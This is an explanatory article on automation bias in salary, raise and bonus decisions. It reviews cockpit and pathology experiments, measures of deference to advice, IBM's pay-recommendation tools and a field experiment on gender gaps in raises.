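# Automation bias in pay and bonus decisions

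## What counts as automation bias in a pay decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, either by accepting its errors or by failing to look for other evidence. Psychologists first described it in pilots. It now matters for pay because employers increasingly give managers a computed figure for a raise, bonus or salary offer and leave the final decision to them. A manager who adopts the figure may have checked it and agreed, or may have barely looked at it. The payroll record is the same in both cases, which is much of the reason the bias is hard to study.

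Few researchers have run the test on pay decisions. Much of the evidence comes from related decisions such as performance ratings and hiring, and the methods come from studies of less similar tasks, including flying in simulated cockpits, examining tissue slides and predicting whether a student will pass a class.

### How employers set pay

Large employers typically start from a salary band, the range they intend to pay for a given job. Once a year senior management sets a budget for raises, usually as a percentage of the payroll, and divides it among departments. A manager with ten subordinates on the same salary and a budget of 3% can give everyone a 3% raise, or give five people 5% and the other five 1%. Bonuses often come out of a bonus pool, a fixed sum that a manager divides among employees, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the rest. The manager's proposals then go to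 a more senior manager or the personnel department for approval.

Middle managers have a good deal of say over other people's income. *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases* (Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka, 2023) studied the salary review of a large technology firm, where 623 middle managers divided budgets for raises among 8,951 employees. The researchers gave some of the managers explicit guidance on how to divide the money but left them free to depart from it. The person deciding is usually also free to depart from a recommended figure, meaning the raise, bonus, salary or rating that a system proposes. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommended figure.

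The figure can enter early, as a suggested performance rating that later affects the raise, or late, as a percentage already filled in beside each name on the review form. It can also be a share of the bonus pool or an offer to a job candidate. It may come from a language model, a statistical model, or a plain formula that combines last year's rating with the employee's place in the salary band. Errors are harder to catch when the figure enters early. If a system proposes too low a rating and the manager accepts it, the low raise that follows will look consistent with the rating to the person who approves it.

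Recommending a raise as a percentage assumes that the current salary is a proper baseline. According to HR Dive, the researchers Gunnell, Karl Schuhmacher and Kristy Towry asked for this reason whether common ways of budgeting for raises let gender gaps persist. If two people with equal records earn $60,000 and $66,000, a recommended 4% raise for both looks even-handed, but it widens the gap between them from $6,000 to $6,240.

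### Two errors from the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when computers were taking over tasks such as planning routes and detecting faults in aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues applied it to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

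Commission and omission errors can both occur in a pay review. Suppose a tool proposes a 2% raise for an employee who took over a second team in the spring, and this change is recorded in her file but was never entered into the tool. A manager who approves the 2% without opening the file makes a commission error. Suppose the tool also flags people whose pay has fallen below the salary band. A manager who looks only at the flagged names, and so misses someone the tool failed to flag, makes an omission error.

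In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often the two errors occur. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, and those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

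The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not seem to explain the result. They answered about 89 of 100 events correctly with the aid, against 84 without it. The aid therefore improved overall accuracy but also created a new kind of mistake. This matters more for pay than for a simulated flight, because an employer has to care who bears the mistakes as well as how many there are. A tool could make most raises more consistent while its uncaught errors fell mainly on, say, people returning from leave.

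Skitka also compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews and found that the crews made about as many errors of both types as the individuals. This gives employers some reason to doubt that an approval step will catch bad figures, although the crews were students sharing a screen, whereas a manager and an approver look at a form days apart.

Other researchers approached the subject through trust and workload. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation (overreliance) from its disuse (neglect). In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) considered automation bias together with complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough, and traced both to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as they do for a manager with thirty reviews to finish by Friday. Both experts and novices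 showed these problems, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Office work has a complication that the cockpit studies lacked. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that staff who decide with the help of an algorithm usually keep the final responsibility but mostly have no say in whether to use it. Some respond by accepting its output without question, and others by avoiding the system where they can.

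Newer definitions keep the core idea. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, prefer the term "cognitive surrender" and treat AI as a third mode of thought beside intuition and deliberation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Under either term, overreliance means relying on a system more than is right, so researchers who claim to find it must specify how much reliance is right.

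### Anchoring, aversion and appreciation

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls a later estimate toward it, whatever the number's source. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The wheel's number had no bearing on the answer, but people who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and people who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

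Unlike the wheel, a recommended raise usually contains information. It may still work as an anchor, and a manager might move just as far toward 5% if a colleague had written the number on a sticky note. Researchers who study AI tools often group anchoring with automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring on an AI's output as one facet of automation bias. The distinction matters for pay because the remedies differ. If any number on the form pulls the decision toward it, telling managers that the tool is fallible will do little, and the employer would have to show the number later or leave it out.

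Experimenters isolate the effect of the source by giving everyone the same number and changing only where it is said to come from. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its reliability warrants, or less than the same advice from a person. Experiments have found both, depending on the task and on what people have seen the algorithm do. One suspected cause of deference is perceived system authority, the belief that a system is objective, expert or backed by the organisation, and that its output should therefore be obeyed.

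People may also show selective adherence, which means following a recommendation when it suits their prior view or interest and rejecting it otherwise. For example, a manager might accept every high figure for favoured employees but argue down high figures for everyone else.

### Measuring deference

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

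weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager first thinks of a 3% raise, then sees a recommendation of 5% and settles on 4.5%. The manager has moved 1.5 of the 2 percentage points toward the recommendation, so the weight given to the advice is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully.

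Rosbach and colleagues list cases where the formula fails. If the manager's first thought was already 5%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the manager reacts against the tool and drops to 2.5%, the weight is −0.25, and a final figure of 5.5% gives 1.25. Many researchers clip negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. An alternative divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. The result stays between 0 and 1 but ignores direction, so the manager who dropped to 2.5% in protest would score about 0.17, which wrongly suggests that the tool persuaded them a little.

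Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI tool moved about 54%. Averages like these can conceal selective adherence. A manager who fully adopts the suggested figure for half the team and ignores it for the other half has a mean weight of 0.5, the same as a manager who moves halfway toward it every time.

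A greater practical problem is that most pay software shows the recommended figure from the start, so the manager never records a first estimate to compare with the final figure. If the form says 5% and the manager enters 4.5%, the tool may have pulled the manager up from 3%, or the manager may have had 4.5% in mind all along. Override rates alone are also ambiguous. If a firm's managers change only one figure in twenty, they may be too ready to accept the tool's recommendations, or the tool may be good.

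Rosbach and colleagues got around this by asking for every judgment twice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's prediction in view. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. In about 7% of all the assisted judgments, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold saw a wrong prediction and ended up on the wrong side. Such a reversal was impossible in most judgments, so the rate among the rest must be higher than 7%. But experts who rate the same image twice without any help also contradict themselves now and then, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often.

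A manager who has thought hard about a raise will probably remember the number two weeks later, so for pay it is often easier to randomise the recommendation. The researcher shows many managers the same employee record and randomly assigns each a form recommending 3% or 5%. If the first group gives 3.3% on average and the second 4.7%, a 2-point difference in the recommendation produced a 1.4-point difference in raises, a pull of 0.7. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the researcher doesn't need to know what each manager would have given otherwise. Adding a group that sees no recommendation shows whether the tool raises pay, lowers it or only makes raises more similar.

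In a similar method, the researcher plants errors in a few recommendations and counts how many go uncorrected. This comes closer to measuring bias, since being influenced by a correct figure is not a problem. But sensible behaviour may also let a planted error through.

### When following the figure is sensible

Suppose a right raise exists, and that the manager and the system each miss it by some random amount, with no relation between their errors. Write m for the typical size of the manager's error and s for the system's. The average of the two figures that lands closest to the right raise then gives the system's figure a weight of m² ÷ (m² + s²). With equally good judges that comes to 0.5, a common benchmark for the rational use of independent advice. If the manager is typically off by 2 points and the system by 1, the best weight is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and the manager in the earlier example,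 with a weight of 0.75, trusted the tool slightly too little. Swap the two error sizes and the best weight falls to 0.2, which makes the same 0.75 a plain case of automation bias. The number says nothing about bias until someone supplies the reliabilities. (If manager and system both lean on the same performance rating, their errors will move together and the simple formula no longer holds.)

Collins uses a version of this point to criticize a well-known experiment. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. During 15 practice rounds, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose examples that matched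 that figure. In the 36 test rounds, the researchers flipped eight correct predictions, which lowered the accuracy of the predictions participants saw to 58.3%.

The researchers also varied how long participants had for each student, from 10 to 25 seconds. On the flipped predictions, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other predictions, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people anchor on the AI's answer and need time to move away from it.

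Collins doubts both the statistics and the label. The interval around the time effect only just excludes zero, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis or publish their data. Disagreement is also a crude signal, because it doesn't show whether a person starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little or defers unless there is a clear reason to object. More fundamentally, the participants had heard that their adviser was right 85% of the time and had watched it perform at that level. Collins argues that following such an adviser is reasonable, even when it turns out to be wrong, and that the error came from the false information.

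The experimenters' mathematical model supports this. Rastogi and colleagues describe a decision-maker who multiplies the odds suggested by the student's record, the odds suggested by the AI and the odds held beforehand, each raised to some power. An unbiased person uses a power of 1 for all three, while someone anchored on the AI uses a power above 1 for the AI's odds.

Suppose a student's record points to failure by 3 to 1, with even odds beforehand, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time, as the experimenters claim, its prediction supplies odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of a pass. Dividing by 3 leaves odds of 1.9 to 1, so an unbiased participant who believes the experimenters should follow the AI. Someone who knew that the true accuracy was 58.3% would get odds of only 1.4 to 1 from the AI and should reject its prediction. To defer as much as the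 unbiased believer, that person would have to raise the AI's odds to a power of about 5. An observer who sees only the two answers therefore cannot tell strong bias from honest belief in a false claim.

Their larger experiment, with 479 people, has the same ambiguity. This time the AI lacked three useful facts that participants could see. People and AI were about equally accurate on their own, at 60 to 62%. Where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for people who saw the AI's prediction. The figure was 43.8% in a group that also learned when the AI's confidence was low and had 25 seconds for those cases. Where the AI was right, its users did better than people working alone, and overall accuracy was 61 to 62% in every group. Collins notes that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also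 made them less likely to follow right ones. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people adjust too much, which fits a meta-analysis of 106 studies that found people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

Collins is right about the label, at least for the flipped predictions, but the objection does not apply to every finding of automation bias. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so no belief about the aid's accuracy could justify following it when a gauge disagreed. The effort of checking the gauges could excuse them, since they also had to steer with a joystick and the aid was usually correct.

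Skitka tested that possibility by removing the effort of checking the gauges. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges point to trouble in the other, and they chose which engine to shut down. The text gave varying reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and people generally went with whichever was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always trust the gauges) to +1 (always trust the computer), the average choice was 0.01. The average was also close to zero in a similar scenario about a car. Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them. The students faced a hypothetical choice and had nothing else to do, so people at work may do worse. Still, the result suggests that the main concern in a pay decision is a manager who never opens the employee's file.

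A pay decision shows automation bias when the person making it had accurate information about the system's reliability and easy access to evidence that the system's figure was wrong, but followed the figure anyway. Without both conditions, accepting a wrong figure shows only that the figure influenced the decision. That influence still matters because an underpaid employee loses the same money whether the manager was biased or misinformed.

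### Pay has no answer key

All of these experiments had correct answers. The student passed or failed, the gauge was or was not in the red zone, and specialists had labelled the tumour cells. With pay, however, an employer cannot find out later that a raise should have been 4% rather than 3%. Two competent managers can defend different numbers within the same salary band, and the employer has no basis for telling either of them that the tool is right 85% of the time. A developer could report how closely a model reproduces past raises, but those raises may contain the unfairness that the employer wants to remove.

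Researchers who study pay need a way to show that a figure is wrong without knowing which figure is right. They can plant errors that nobody would defend, such as a raise calculated from another employee's rating. But gross mistakes are easier to catch than subtle ones. A manager who catches a mistyped rating may still approve a half-point shortfall that affects every part-time worker. Researchers also have to limit the number of planted errors, because people stop trusting a tool that often gives absurd results. Rastogi and colleagues used only eight flipped predictions for that reason.

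A subtler method is to have the tool propose different raises for employees with equal records. If two employees have the same job, rating and experience, and the tool proposes 3% for one and 5% for the other, at least one figure is wrong, whatever the right raise is. Researchers can choose at random which employee gets the higher figure. If a manager sees both records and leaves the gap in place, they have let through an error they could have noticed. But accepting 3% may be sensible for a manager who sees only one record and has nothing to compare it with. Whether the form shows one employee per page or the whole team in a table therefore partly determines what such a study can prove.

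The researcher can also leave the figure unchanged and test whether the manager ignores other information. The file contains something the tool did not have, such as the second team taken on in the spring, and the researcher records whether the manager opens the file and whether the raise changes. This method is closest to Mosier and Skitka's original idea of a cue that replaces the search for information. Collins's objection also applies here, because skipping a file that rarely changes anything is a reasonable way to save time. Ignoring evidence therefore counts as bias only if the evidence is clearly relevant and takes almost no effort to consult.

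A coarser check, for a whole payroll, is the adjusted pay gap, which is the difference in pay between two groups that remains after comparing people in similar jobs with similar records. An employer can calculate it before and after introducing a tool. Any change would reflect both the tool's figures and the managers' overrides, and the employer could separate the two only if it had kept the recommended figures as well as the final ones.

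## Where do algorithms recommend pay today, and how closely are they followed?

By the end of 2026, a manager could get a pay recommendation from the employer's own software, a specialist vendor's tool or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Employers talk freely about adopting these tools but have published almost nothing about how often managers accept the recommendations. The main exception is IBM, which has used software to recommend raises since 2012, but the published evidence on acceptance there consists of one percentage and a few general remarks.

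### Tools in use at the end of 2026

On 1 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that American companies had begun using AI to work out salaries, bonuses and annual raises. *На сколько вам повысят зарплату?* (Antipov, 2026) compiles the report's main findings in Russian from excerpts and summaries. The consulting firm Marsh surveyed 450 organisations and found that more than half were considering AI for pay planning. In a separate Marsh survey of 1,001 American organisations in July, about 70% reported some automation of their pay processes, but only 1% had reached an advanced level. The most common uses of AI included estimating market pay, recommending raises and assigning jobs to levels, so a firm can count as using AI for pay without showing a manager a figure for a particular employee.

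In October 2025 Syndio, a company that sells software for checking whether pay is fair, released an AI agent called Syndi that recommends a salary offer for each job candidate to the hiring manager. According to The Washington Post's *Can you trust AI with your next pay raise?* (2026), the agent uses the employer's pay policies, market rates and company targets, and explains each recommendation. In May 2026 Syndio added a product called Decisions, which also takes the budget into account and lets the employer record each pay decision and the reasons for it. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA arrive pour les salaires et ça ne va pas vous plaire*, adds that Syndio's software compares a person's career history and performance with those of colleagues. Guillaud names Microsoft, Siemens and Walmart as Syndio customers, though any of them may be buying only the fairness checks.

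Antipov describes several other arrangements. The chemical company Albemarle built its own agent, Comp-Pilot, from its pay rules, salary records and market data. It used the agent first for hiring and later for promotions. Management says preparing a salary offer now takes minutes instead of days, and that pay specialists spend 10–20% less effort on routine work. Nextdoor compares a new hire's proposed pay with that of existing staff, and Reddit gathers information on what other companies pay. Stello and SAP have also launched pay tools in the past year. Workday plans to give its first customers an agent in 2027 that will collect the information needed for a pay decision. The agent may or may not recommend a figure.

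The experience of TD Synnex, a distributor of computer equipment, shows why an employer might want managers to follow the recommended figure closely. About three years ago its management suspected that a merger had left people in similar jobs on very different salaries. An audit confirmed this, and correcting the differences was expensive. The company plans to try Syndio's AI in 2027, so that managers get recommendations while they are still discussing pay. An employer that buys a tool to even out salaries will see many overrides as the problem it paid to remove, which gives it a reason to make overriding harder, even while it tells managers that the decision is theirs.

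### What surveys of use can and cannot show

Resume Builder, a careers website, surveyed 1,342 American managers in June 2025. More than 60% said they used AI to inform decisions about their employees. Over half of that group, or more than 30% of all the managers surveyed, said they used it to help determine raises, promotions or layoffs. Around 20% of the AI users, or about 12% of all the managers, often let it make decisions without human input. That question covered staff decisions in general, so it is unclear how many let AI set raises on its own. The Washington Post reports that only a third of the AI users had received any formal training in using it to manage people.

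Managers who say they use AI to help determine raises may or may not adopt the figures it gives them. One manager might ask ChatGPT what accountants in Denver typically earn, find the answer implausible and ignore it. Another might paste in ten performance reviews, ask for ten percentages and copy them onto the form. Employers usually have no record of what a general chatbot recommended, so they can't measure adoption afterwards.

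HiBob, which sells personnel software, published a survey in November 2026 that found AI informing pay rises (50%), promotions (51%) and performance ratings (64%). HR (human resources) professionals who use AI to review decisions about staff answered the more detailed questions, and their position differs from that of a manager filling in a form. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) reports that 73% had used AI information to challenge a manager's proposal, and 43% said an AI-informed review had led to a more favourable final decision on a pay rise.

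HiBob presents these answers as good news for employees, and they do suggest that AI can prompt people to reconsider a pay decision as well as replace their judgment. But "more favourable" counts only changes in one direction, so a respondent who raised one person's pay and cut five others' could still give that answer. A challenge to a manager also doesn't show independent judgment, because the challenger may have trusted the software over the manager. HiBob's setting is useful for research in one respect, because the manager proposes a figure before the AI-informed review. The employer therefore has a first estimate on record and could calculate how far the final decision moved from it.

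### IBM's tools, from Proactive Retention to Compensation Advisor

IBM has experimented with machine learning in pay since 2010. Its first widely used tool, Proactive Retention, was meant to stop valuable people from leaving. *Case Study of IBM's Use of Cognitive People Analytics* (Sheopuri, 2018), written by a manager of IBM's people analytics, describes the tool. It used 11 pieces of information to predict how likely an employee was to leave, weighed the cost of a raise against the cost of losing that person, and recommended a raise.

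Suppose that replacing an engineer would cost $100,000, and that a $6,000 raise would cut the chance of the engineer leaving this year from 20% to 5%. The raise would prevent an expected loss of $15,000, which is more than it costs. A second engineer does equally good work but has only a 4% chance of leaving. Even if the same raise removed that risk, it would save only $4,000, so the tool would not recommend it. A manager who believes that raises should reward good work might understand this advice and still override it, because the tool estimates the cost of keeping someone, not what the person has earned.

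Later tools used more information. In May 2019 SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, described a program called CogniPay, which evaluated an employee's performance, what other employers paid for similar jobs and the demand for similar skills. It also used IBM's forecast of its own need for those skills and the resignation rate among people who had them. Three months later, Business Insider India's *IBM is using its AI star Watson to pinpoint salaries* (2019) described Compensation Advisor with Watson, which gave managers a salary range as a guideline. The two may be one program under different names. Guillaud also lists length of service, the employee's risk of leaving and the cost of a replacement among Compensation Advisor's inputs, so it seems to have kept the logic of Proactive Retention.

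The recommendations have taken different forms. In late 2019 they ranged from a high increase to an average one to none. Fortune (2023) described a system that identified employees who qualified for a raise or promotion and sent the list to managers to cross-check. Managers could ask why someone was missing and might learn, for instance, that the employee lacked a required certificate. A list like this makes the omission errors that Mosier and Skitka described more likely, because a manager has to think of the missing person before asking about them. By late 2026, according to Antipov, IBM was adding generative AI to Compensation Advisor, which helps managers compare possible raises.

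Skills have become central to IBM's pay recommendations. IBM's HR chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, told HR Brew (2026) that developing new skills affects base pay, and the CHRO Association, a body for heads of HR, reports that IBM applies the same principle to share awards. In *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR*, LaMoreaux says that recommended raises are based on skills, their scarcity in the market and years in the role, and that the manager always makes the final decision on the amount.

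IBM's *The business case for AI in HR* says that software infers employees' skills from résumés, sales records, digital badges and other traces of their work, with an accuracy of 85–95%. Employees and managers can check the resulting profiles. Sheopuri describes inferred expertise as part of the data that IBM's HR tools use. If the software misses a scarce skill and nobody corrects the profile, the error can carry through to the recommended raise.

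The same IBM report argues that managers need the tool because they should weigh more factors than a person can handle unaided. The tool reviews dozens of data points, including figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and estimates of what it would cost to replace the employee. Managers can change the recommended figure, but if IBM is right, they cannot check everything behind it. They can notice that the profile leaves out a difficult client or a second team, but they will mostly have to trust the market rate and the forecast demand.

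### How often do IBM managers say no?

In December 2019 Joanna Daly, IBM's vice president for compensation, told SHRM that "less than 5 percent of managers have disagreed with these recommendations". This appears to be the only acceptance figure any large employer has published for a pay tool. IBM itself says only that managers "tend to follow" the recommendations and can override them for any employee. Albemarle's published results cover time and workload, and TD Synnex has not started its trial.

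Daly's figure was a share of managers, but a later report gives it as a share of recommendations. Warsaw Business Journal's *Firms increasingly use AI to monitor and evaluate staff* (2026) reports that IBM managers reject the suggestions in fewer than 5% of cases. The two measures can differ widely. If 100 managers each have ten employees, and 40 of the managers change one figure each, then 4% of the recommendations are rejected but 40% of the managers have rejected one. With no new data behind it, the 2026 version looks like a loose retelling of the 2019 statement, and it would be unwise to treat the two as independent evidence that acceptance has held steady for seven years.

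Even the original wording doesn't show why managers followed the recommendations or whether they should have. Managers can disagree with a figure and approve it anyway. If the tool offers a range or a broad category such as "average", they can follow it while choosing the exact amount themselves. A manager who already planned to give 4% would count as following a recommendation of 3% to 6%. Nobody outside IBM can judge how many recommendations managers should have rejected.

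IBM's staff and unions have a less flattering explanation for the low rate. Guillaud, citing a report in the French business magazine *Capital*, writes that they see Compensation Advisor as the real arbiter of raises. They complain that managers and HR staff often follow its recommendations because anyone who contests one has to justify doing so. If that is right, a manager may click to approve a figure without believing in it, just to avoid writing an argument against it. (Experiments on the effort of overriding test this explanation more directly.) Guillaud reports the complaint second-hand and gives no count of how many managers behave this way. The complaint is still consistent with everything IBM has said, since managers can be free to override a recommendation even if they have to give a reason each time.

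IBM says the system can continue to learn from managers' decisions, so their reasons for complying also matter for its future recommendations. If managers approve doubtful figures to avoid paperwork, those approvals will look the same in the data as real agreement, and later versions may recommend the same figures with more apparent support. To prevent this, IBM would need to know which figures managers checked before approving them.

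### Does following the tool keep people at IBM?

IBM's main argument for the recommendations is that employees stay when managers follow them. In *An Algorithm May Decide Your Next Pay Raise* (Fisher, *Fortune*, 2019), Diane Gherson, then IBM's HR chief, describes a group of employees for whom the data indicated that a 10% raise would cut the risk of leaving by 90%. Managers who did not take the advice lost employees at twice the rate of managers who did. Mercer's *Recruiting and retention practices*, based on a discussion with IBM executives, reports that retention was 33% higher in teams whose managers followed the recommendations.

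These numbers are hard to reconcile. If one group's retention is 33% higher than another's and its attrition is half as high, about 20% of its people must have left, against 40% in the other group. Such rates are possible over several years or among people with unusually scarce skills, but the two claims more likely cover different periods or groups.

A larger difficulty is that managers chose whether to follow the tool, which could distort the result. Gherson noted, for example, that a manager may have good reasons for wanting an employee to leave. If that manager turns down the recommended raise and the employee goes, IBM's comparison records a departure under a manager who ignored the advice. A manager who has heard that an employee is about to accept another job may also spend the money on someone else.

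This can produce IBM's result even if the tool has no effect. Suppose it recommends a raise for one person on each of 100 teams, and that 15 of them will leave and 85 will stay whether or not they get the raise. Their managers have some idea who is leaving. They follow the recommendation for 75 people, of whom 9 leave, and reject it for 25, of whom 6 leave. The departure rate is then 12% where managers followed the tool and 24% where they did not.

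Managers who follow the tool may also have other advantages. Those in a growing division, for example, may have both a larger budget for raises and a team that wants to stay. And even if the raises did keep people, a manager who gave the same 10% without seeing a recommendation might have done just as well. To show that the tool itself helps, IBM would have to compare managers with equal budgets, some of whom saw the recommendations and some of whom did not.

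Some accounts present the difference in attrition between teams whose managers follow the tool and other teams as a reduction across the whole company. SHRM reported in May 2019 that IBM estimated a 50% reduction in attrition from managers acting on CogniPay. But if fewer than 5% of managers disagreed with the tool, the group with higher attrition was small. Suppose attrition is 10% on teams whose managers follow the tool and 20% on the rest. If 5% of employees are in the second group, overall attrition is 10.5%, and persuading every remaining manager to follow the tool would lower it only to 10%. A company-wide fall of half would have to be measured from before IBM introduced the tool, and many other things at IBM changed over those years.

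The claimed savings have a similar weakness. Sheopuri credits Proactive Retention with more than $250 million in net benefit. SHRM explains that IBM reached a later estimate, of over $100 million from three HR tools, by adding up the hiring and training costs it avoided and the value of workers who would probably have left. Nobody can observe who would have left. If the model wrongly flags a contented employee, who then takes the raise and stays, the error looks like a successful retention.

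IBM's own guide for employers says that nobody can attribute a return to such a tool with certainty, and it recommends before-and-after comparisons and control groups. According to Mercer's *Building the business case*, IBM piloted the program with 30 managers in one small market before extending it, so most managers were at first setting pay without the recommendations and could have served as a control group. None of the accounts of the retention results mentions one.

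## What happens when people setting real pay are shown a figure?

In January 2020, a large technology firm randomly assigned some managers to see a recommended raise for each employee and others to see none, a comparison missing from IBM's accounts of its own tool. Alfitian and colleagues designed the experiment, which covered the 623 managers and 8,951 employees described earlier. Under the firm's usual procedure, women received raises about 12% smaller than those of comparable men. This difference disappeared where managers saw a recommendation for each person, even though they entered the exact recommended figure for only about 9% of employees.

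Three more field studies looked at other kinds of figure: a market median already typed into a form, a market median that employers looked up, and wage suggestions from a model trained on old job postings. The trial of the model never got beyond a pilot. None of the completed studies were designed to show people wrong figures, so they measure the figures' influence rather than automation bias.

### One salary review in four versions

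The firm normally budgets for raises at a flat rate for each country, such as 2.5% of a team's salaries. Managers type a raise for each person into a software tool and are supposed to take performance into account. The experiment replaced the flat rate with a formula that budgets more for people who are low in their salary band:

budgeted raise, as a share of salary = (1 − p²) × k ÷ current salary

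Here p is the employee's position in the band, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and k is the amount budgeted for someone at the bottom. According to an earlier version of the study, *Closing the Gender Pay Gap within Firms* (Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka, 2022), k is the midpoint of the band multiplied by the country's budget rate and by an adjustment that keeps the total within the existing budget. Because p is squared, the budgeted amount falls slowly at first and then faster as p rises. It is 96% of k for an employee a fifth of the way up the band, 75% at the midpoint, and 36% four-fifths of the way up.

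Suppose Dana and Erik have the same job, with a pay band from $60,000 to $100,000. Dana earns $68,000, so her p is 0.2, and Erik earns $92,000, so his is 0.8. With a country rate of 2.5% and an adjustment of 1.25, k is $80,000 × 0.025 × 1.25, or $2,500. The formula gives a budget of $2,400 for Dana's raise (3.5% of her salary) and $900 for Erik's (1.0% of his). If their manager follows it, the gap between their salaries falls from $24,000 to $22,500. A flat 2.5% raise for both would widen it to $24,600.

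The researchers assigned managers at random to one of four groups. If Dana and Erik were the whole team, their manager would have had the following budget and seen the following figures:

| Group | Managers in the group | Budget for raises | Figure beside Dana | Figure beside Erik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72 | $4,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Budget | 185 | $3,300 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Guidance Range | 181 | $3,300 | 3.2–3.9% | 0.9–1.1% |
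| Guidance Value | 185 | $3,300 | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Managers in the control group saw only the country rate. The Budget group also saw the team's average rate, calculated by adding up the formula's amounts for everyone on the team. The Guidance Range group saw, in addition, a range from 10% below to 10% above each person's budgeted raise, and the Guidance Value group saw the budgeted raise itself. Because even control managers had a number beside each name, the experiment compares different kinds of figures and doesn't test the effect of showing a figure against showing none.

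Dana and Erik's manager gets $700 less than under the usual procedure, because the pair are paid fairly well for their job. The money goes to managers elsewhere in the business unit whose teams are lower in their pay bands. The firm told managers to still consider performance, which the guidance did not take into account.

The formula does not use gender. It could help women only because they earned 2.3% less on average than men in the same job. The gap between all women and men in the same country and business unit was larger, at about 13%, but most of that came from women and men holding different jobs. The formula could not reduce that part of the gap because it compares people with others in their own band.

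### What happened to women's raises

Alfitian and colleagues expressed each raise as a percentage of the country rate so that they could compare countries with different budgets. In the control group, men received 100% of that rate on average, and women with the same job and position in the band received 11.65 percentage points less. With a country rate of 2.5% and a salary of $80,000, the difference is only about $233 a year, but later percentage raises build on it.

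The difference shrank to 1.6 points in the Budget group and 2.6 points in the Guidance Range group. In the Guidance Value group it reversed, with women receiving 1.2 points more than comparable men. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Men's raises did not fall detectably in any group, partly because the same sum is a larger percentage of a low salary than of a high one.

Managers who disliked the new scheme could have used their separate promotion budget, which the experiment left alone, to top up the pay of people who had lost out. Salaries after the review, which include money from every source, show no sign of this. In the control group, women ended up with salaries 0.75% lower than those of men who had the same job and the same salary beforehand. This difference was also gone in the Guidance Value group.

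The shortfall in women's raises seems to have come from teams led by men. In the control group, women with male managers ended the review 0.85% behind comparable men, while women with female managers ended it 0.78% ahead, a difference that could be chance. The Budget and Guidance Value versions closed the gap among male managers. Among female managers, all three versions may have shifted pay slightly towards men. Alfitian and colleagues conclude that a formula that ignores gender corrects unfairness where it exists and does not favour women as such. This is plausible, but only 55 of the 247 managers whose gender was known were women, and if they were spread evenly, about six of them were in the control group.

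### Was it the money or the number?

The displayed figure probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the gap in raises also fell by 86% in the Budget group, whose managers never saw a recommended raise for any individual. The reduction was 110% among managers who were also shown the figure, but the difference between the two groups is smaller than the margin of error. In their 2023 paper, the researchers attribute most of the effect to money moving from well-paid teams to less well-paid ones.

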